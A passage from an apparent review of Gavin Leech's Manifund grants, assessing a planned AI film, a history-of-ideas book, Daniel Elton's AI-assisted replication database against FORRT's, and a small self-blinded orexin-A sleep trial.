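Leech was also right to worry about competition. *The AI Doc*, a documentary whose makers interviewed the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, is already out, and its producers discuss it in Info-Tech Research Group's *The Most Insidious AI Narrative*. Luca Guadagnino has made *Artificial*, a drama about OpenAI starring Andrew Garfield as its chief executive, Sam Altman. Neither film is mainly about gradual disempowerment, so Salaba's theme may still be available, but his viewers would already have had the chance to see a film about AI.

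*Artificial* also shows how hard distribution can be. It lost its agreed distributor, probably because it portrays OpenAI unflatteringly, according to *Hollywood se dostává pod vliv AI a jejích tvůrců* (2026) in the Czech magazine Reflex. It still had a London premiere in October, which was crowded according to Novinky's *AI jako výbušné i hravé téma* (2026). The film's director, Guadagnino, and his cast are famous, an advantage Salaba would not have if a distributor backed out.

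### A history of ideas about the future

In May 2026 Leech gave $13,000 to a writer working on a history of how people have thought about the future. In a two-sentence case for the grant on Manifund, he called "Tom" a true scholar and the author of the best book on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). Tom already had a publisher for the new book, and Leech was keen to see where he would take it.

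Tom is almost certainly Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas whose book *X-Risk* is about how people discovered that humanity could go extinct. In *Existential risk and human extinction* (2020), which covers similar ground, Moynihan connects concern about extinction to philosophers separating facts about nature from human values. People who believe that the universe is good in itself can expect goodness to outlast humanity, but if values depend on beings who can reason, human extinction could end those values, and preventing it becomes a moral task.

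The new book is broader and will look at how people changed their ethical views as they learned more about the world, and at what they thought humanity's biggest priorities were. The author hopes that past mistakes will show how people may be misjudging the future now. He also asks whether moral revolutions have a structure, as scientific ones may, alluding to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn argued that sciences go through long periods of routine work until problems build up and a new framework replaces the old one. Finding a similar pattern in ethics could help people notice when problems are building up in their own moral framework, though a historian can easily find patterns by choosing examples that fit.

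The book fits Leech's stated interest in macrostrategy, the study of the biggest choices facing humanity. It is also more likely than the film to appear, because the author works alone and has already published and promoted several books. Moynihan's most recent, the 74-page *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought*, came out in March 2026, two months before the grant, so it can't be the one Leech funded.

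But having a publisher also weakens the case for the grant, because the author might well have written the book anyway. The money is for full-time writing, and $13,000 pays for about four months at $40,000 a year, the rate Leech had considered very good value for Grietzer. That could get the book out sooner or give the author time for more research, especially if the publisher's advance is small. Leech didn't mention an advance or say what the author would do without the grant.

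The author thinks the book is most likely to fail because the relevant audiences won't read it. A publisher can help, but an academic one may not help much. Moynihan's March book costs about $120 in hardback, which will put off most people without access to a university library. If the new book is priced similarly, putting a few thousand dollars towards a free online edition might gain it more readers than another month of writing.

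## Grants for a replication database and a sleep experiment

Two of Leech's grants went to science outside AI safety. In December 2025 he gave $10,000, about 6% of his total, to the Metascience Observatory, which uses AI to build its database of replications. Seven months earlier he had given $500 to three bloggers who wanted to test on themselves whether a nasal spray could reduce how much sleep they need.

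### Why replications are hard to find

Anyone relying on a published result would like to know whether another team has repeated the study and got the same answer, because results often fail to replicate. Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, in *Did you know this study was replicated?*, cite a large 2026 project that tested claims from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences and found that about half held up. Effects that do replicate tend to be smaller, averaging half their original size, according to Hartmann, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) in *Tracking and mainstreaming replications in the social, cognitive, and behavioral sciences*.

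Researchers have published thousands of replications, but there is no standard index of them. Some are in the supplementary files of more than 20 large replication projects, and others are on preprint servers. Many failed attempts never appear anywhere. Scientists can therefore keep building on a result without knowing that someone has already failed to reproduce it.

Citations don't seem to correct this. The Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training (FORRT), a largely volunteer group, keeps a database of replications. FORRT's *Explore replication and reproduction evidence* shows that original studies keep gaining citations whether replications fail or succeed. The group warns that this is only a description, since researchers don't choose at random which studies to replicate.

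### How Elton's pipeline works

Daniel Elton trained as a physicist and spent three years as a staff scientist at the US National Institutes of Health. His Metascience Observatory is meant to cover replications in every field, including ones like materials science where there is little data on reliability. He guesses that perhaps 1% of papers are replications, so most of the work is in finding them. His pipeline has five steps:

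1. It searches for papers using a set of keywords, and a language model filters the results.
2. It downloads the papers that remain.
3. Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, screens them for replications.
4. The AI extraction system pulls out the results, including statistical data.
5. The pipeline enters the results in a public database.

Elton would like to run all this about once a month with little human help, but he hasn't managed that yet. About 2,000 papers have passed screening and are waiting for extraction, and he calls his search method "pretty basic".

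In August 2026 he published a report on what he had learned so far. The database's reliability depends on how accurately the AI reads papers, and a wrong entry could make a sound result look discredited. Elton last evaluated the extraction system in February 2026 and it has changed since, so any accuracy figure from then may no longer apply. He now wants donors to fund a more thorough evaluation, among other things.

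The database sorts replications into four kinds:

- **Direct:** researchers repeat the original experiment as closely as they can.
- **Close experiment:** they test the same claim with slightly different methods.
- **Close extension:** they test whether the effect holds more widely, usually in a different group of people.
- **Conceptual:** they look for a similar general effect in a different way and a different context.

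These labels matter most when a replication fails. The Good Science Project gives the hypothetical example of a Berkeley lab trying to extend a Harvard lab's result to a different type of cell. If the Berkeley lab got a different answer, it might blame the cells, when the real cause was a difference in how fast the two labs stirred an enzyme. A direct replication, with the same type of cell, would rule out the cells and make the real cause easier to find.

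The labels also affect comparisons between fields. Elton says direct replications are rare outside psychology, while close extensions are very common in genetics and biomedicine. Counting every failure equally could make genetics look less reliable than psychology just because geneticists had tested whether their results applied to more people.

One commenter on Manifund wanted the database to record changes in method as well, since a simple "failed" could hide the most interesting part of a disagreement. Elton decided against it because someone would have to judge whether each change mattered, even details such as whether the room had windows, and he didn't think that was his project's job. He also argued that scientists usually make general claims, so it is fair to test them in new conditions. This is reasonable for a database, but a reader who finds a failed extension still has to open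 both papers to see how the methods differed.

Elton's longer-term idea of ranking journals by reproducibility is riskier. He hopes it would shift attention from citation counts to the quality of the work. But researchers often pick famous or surprising results to replicate, so a journal could rank badly because its papers attract sceptics. FORRT warns against reading its own journal figures this way.

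### Were the existing databases "easy to beat"?

Leech justified the grant in three sentences. He had followed Elton's work for years and thought it could achieve a lot with AI agents. He believed Elton understood both the technical problems and how academics would probably react, and had good ideas for getting the results into real discussions. His strongest claim was that existing collections of follow-up studies were extremely poor "for stupid reasons" and therefore "easy to beat".

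He had a point about coverage. FORRT's main database covered 1,137 replication reports in February 2025, almost three years after it began, and more than 160 people had contributed to it. Hartmann and colleagues admit that the early collection favoured famous studies. A language model that can read papers continuously should be able to find many replications that volunteers missed.

But FORRT has also automated its search. Its software now looks for papers described as replications in their title or abstract, then uses rules and a language model to identify the original study, the outcome and a sentence that supports it. Two people check every entry, and a project leader settles disagreements. Weinerova and colleagues report that FORRT's newer database, FLoRA, had about 2,100 pairs of original and repeat studies by mid-2026, with another 1,000 waiting for checks. FORRT's *Has this study been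 replicated?*, a search tool built on FLoRA, has since grown to more than 4,700 original findings. That count includes reproductions, in which researchers reanalyse the original data instead of collecting new data.

Elton's description of FORRT's database as covering "only psychology" is out of date. It was roughly true of the older database, where most entries came from psychology journals, but FLoRA accepts studies from any field. FORRT made this possible partly by leaving out statistical data such as effect sizes. Elton's pipeline could add the most by supplying that data, since a replication labelled "successful" may have found an effect only half the original size.

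FORRT is further ahead at getting replications in front of people, which was one of Leech's reasons for backing Elton. FORRT's *Making Replications Count*, a project with UK government funding, includes a browser extension that shows replications beside Google Scholar results and a tool that checks a researcher's saved papers for known replications. Elton would like to build a game in which players estimate the odds that a study replicated, and FORRT already has a simpler guessing game.

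When Leech made the grant, it was probably easy to build a larger database than the existing collections, but they have since grown. Elton now wants to merge his database with FORRT's two. That would be better for readers than another separate database, and it could combine his statistics with FORRT's human checks. Those checks may become the bottleneck, because applying FORRT's two-person rule to Elton's backlog of 2,000 papers would require at least 4,000 checks.

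### What the $10,000 added

Before Leech funded the project, Elton won $25,000 for it from ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists the award as one of 42, chosen from 654 applications. Leech's money brought the total of the two grants to $35,000.

The project would therefore almost certainly have started without him. Leech didn't say what another $10,000 would pay for, but it was most likely more of Elton's time. The first $35,000 seems to have paid for a working pipeline and an initial report. By the second half of 2026 Elton was raising money again, for the backlog, the evaluation and a better search. Without Leech's share, Elton might have had to start fundraising sooner or do less.

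Leech also left out that he had worked on the existing databases himself. FORRT's *Giant Database of Replication Studies*, an earlier funding request listed among Leech's projects on Manifund, names him as a team member. The team wanted to train people to add and check entries, and to work with another database to reach about 7,000 studies. It thought collecting the studies would be the easy part and that people might not use the database.

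Leech also co-authored two papers on the subject. His website lists 150 hours of work on the Hartmann paper and 10 on *The Replication Database* (2024), which has more than 90 authors and drew on a dataset he had compiled.

This doesn't look like favouritism, because Elton's project could have seemed like a competitor to FORRT when Leech made the grant, and nothing suggests that any of the money came back to Leech. But it would have been useful for donors to know about the connection. Leech's verdict of "extremely poor" is more convincing if they know he had spent weeks on the problem, and they could have asked why he was backing a new database instead of the one he had helped with.

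His other tie is harder to judge because Elton lists Leech on the Observatory's three-person scientific advisory board "as of 2026" without saying when he joined. He had no board seat to declare when he made the grant if he joined after December 2025, but he should have disclosed the tie if he had already joined or agreed to join.

### The orexin experiment

The $500 grant helped fund a trial of orexin-A, a molecule in the brain that helps keep people awake. People who lack it develop a form of narcolepsy, and drug companies are testing medicines that imitate it. Sam Harsimony and two pseudonymous bloggers, niplav and No Magic Pill, wanted to know whether it could let healthy people sleep less without ill effects later. They thought companies had little reason to find out, because nobody can patent a natural hormone and US regulators don't count ordinary sleep as a disease.

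In their Manifund proposal, the three estimated a return of 520 to 1, but their figures of $2.6 billion in expected benefits for $5,000 give about 520,000 to 1, which is a good reason to distrust the inputs. Their forecasts were more cautious, with a 45% to 75% chance of a null result and a 2% to 10% chance that orexin would work without catch-up sleep.

*Sleep experiment initial results and notes*, by niplav, No Magic Pill and Harsimony, describes a trial run in five-day blocks. Each participant prepared two nasal sprays, one containing 100 micrograms of orexin-A in water and the other a placebo. To blind themselves, participants planned to put each spray in a container with a labelled slip of paper and shuffle the containers until they no longer knew which was which.

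They slept 5 to 5.5 hours instead of their usual 7 to 7.5, then picked a spray at random the next day. After a normal night, they had another short night and took the other spray. The block ended with two normal nights and a day of tests without either spray. At midday and in the evening on spray days, they took the tests of reaction speed, attention and memory and rated how sleepy they felt. Fitbit wristbands recorded their sleep.

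Sleep on the night after each spray mattered most, because the participants weren't interested in another stimulant. If orexin only worked like coffee, they would still need to catch up on sleep.

| Measure | Orexin | Placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep the following night | 8.60 hours | 8.27 hours | 0.54 |
| Average reaction time | 256.0 ms | 253.3 ms | 0.62 |
| Correct answers on the attention test | 69.7 | 67.4 | 0.30 |
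| Digits remembered, forwards plus backwards | 15.2 | 15.5 | 0.32 |
| Sleepiness (higher is sleepier) | 3.29 | 2.98 | 0.11 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if orexin did nothing, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. None of these is close to that threshold. The participants slept about 20 minutes longer after orexin, the opposite of the hoped-for effect.

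This is weak evidence that orexin doesn't work, though. One participant didn't know that the Fitbit needed regular syncing, so the sleep figures come from two people and 17 nights for each spray. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 45 minutes less sleep after orexin to almost an hour and a half more. The trial therefore couldn't rule out that orexin reduces sleep by 45 minutes a night, which would be a remarkable result.

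The orexin may also have been damaged. Niplav's supply sat uncooled in customs for more than a week, and the participants had to dissolve the powder and freeze some of it. They weren't sure a nasal spray would get the orexin into the brain.

The most serious criticism was about the dose. In a comment on the results, freemany, who works on orexin trials in mice and is planning one in people, pointed out that earlier human studies had sprayed 1.55 to 1.78 milligrams. That is 15 to 18 times the 100 micrograms used in this experiment, which in freemany's experience is a common effective dose for a mouse. The 2.5 millilitres of liquid was also enough for some to run out of the nose or down the throat.

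A higher dose might not be enough either. Two of the four human studies freemany listed were in people with narcolepsy, who are already short of orexin. The other two were in healthy men and measured nerve activity and blood-pressure reflexes, not whether the men needed less sleep.

The three have accepted the point about the dose and are buying more orexin for a second trial. They will use a higher dose and drop the sleep deprivation, which niplav found extremely uncomfortable. Instead they will sleep as long as they like every night and see whether they sleep less after taking orexin. This should let them collect far more data, though it won't test whether orexin helps someone recover from a short night.

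Leech's whole explanation for the $500 grant was "strong team with nose in the game", and that brevity was reasonable for such a small sum. Calling the team strong was fair. Niplav had already run four self-blinded trials and No Magic Pill had run one, and the three published their null result with the data and code, as they had promised.

Still, the proposal cited an earlier human study that used about 15 times the dose the participants took. Leech could have asked about this in one comment, which could have saved them months of bad nights, a much greater loss to them than the $500. Niplav reported being almost completely unproductive on the short-sleep days. A trial this small could have detected a dramatic effect, but its main use was to expose practical mistakes before anyone paid for a bigger one. Niplav was glad to have done a short trial first because it uncovered the Fitbit problem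 early.
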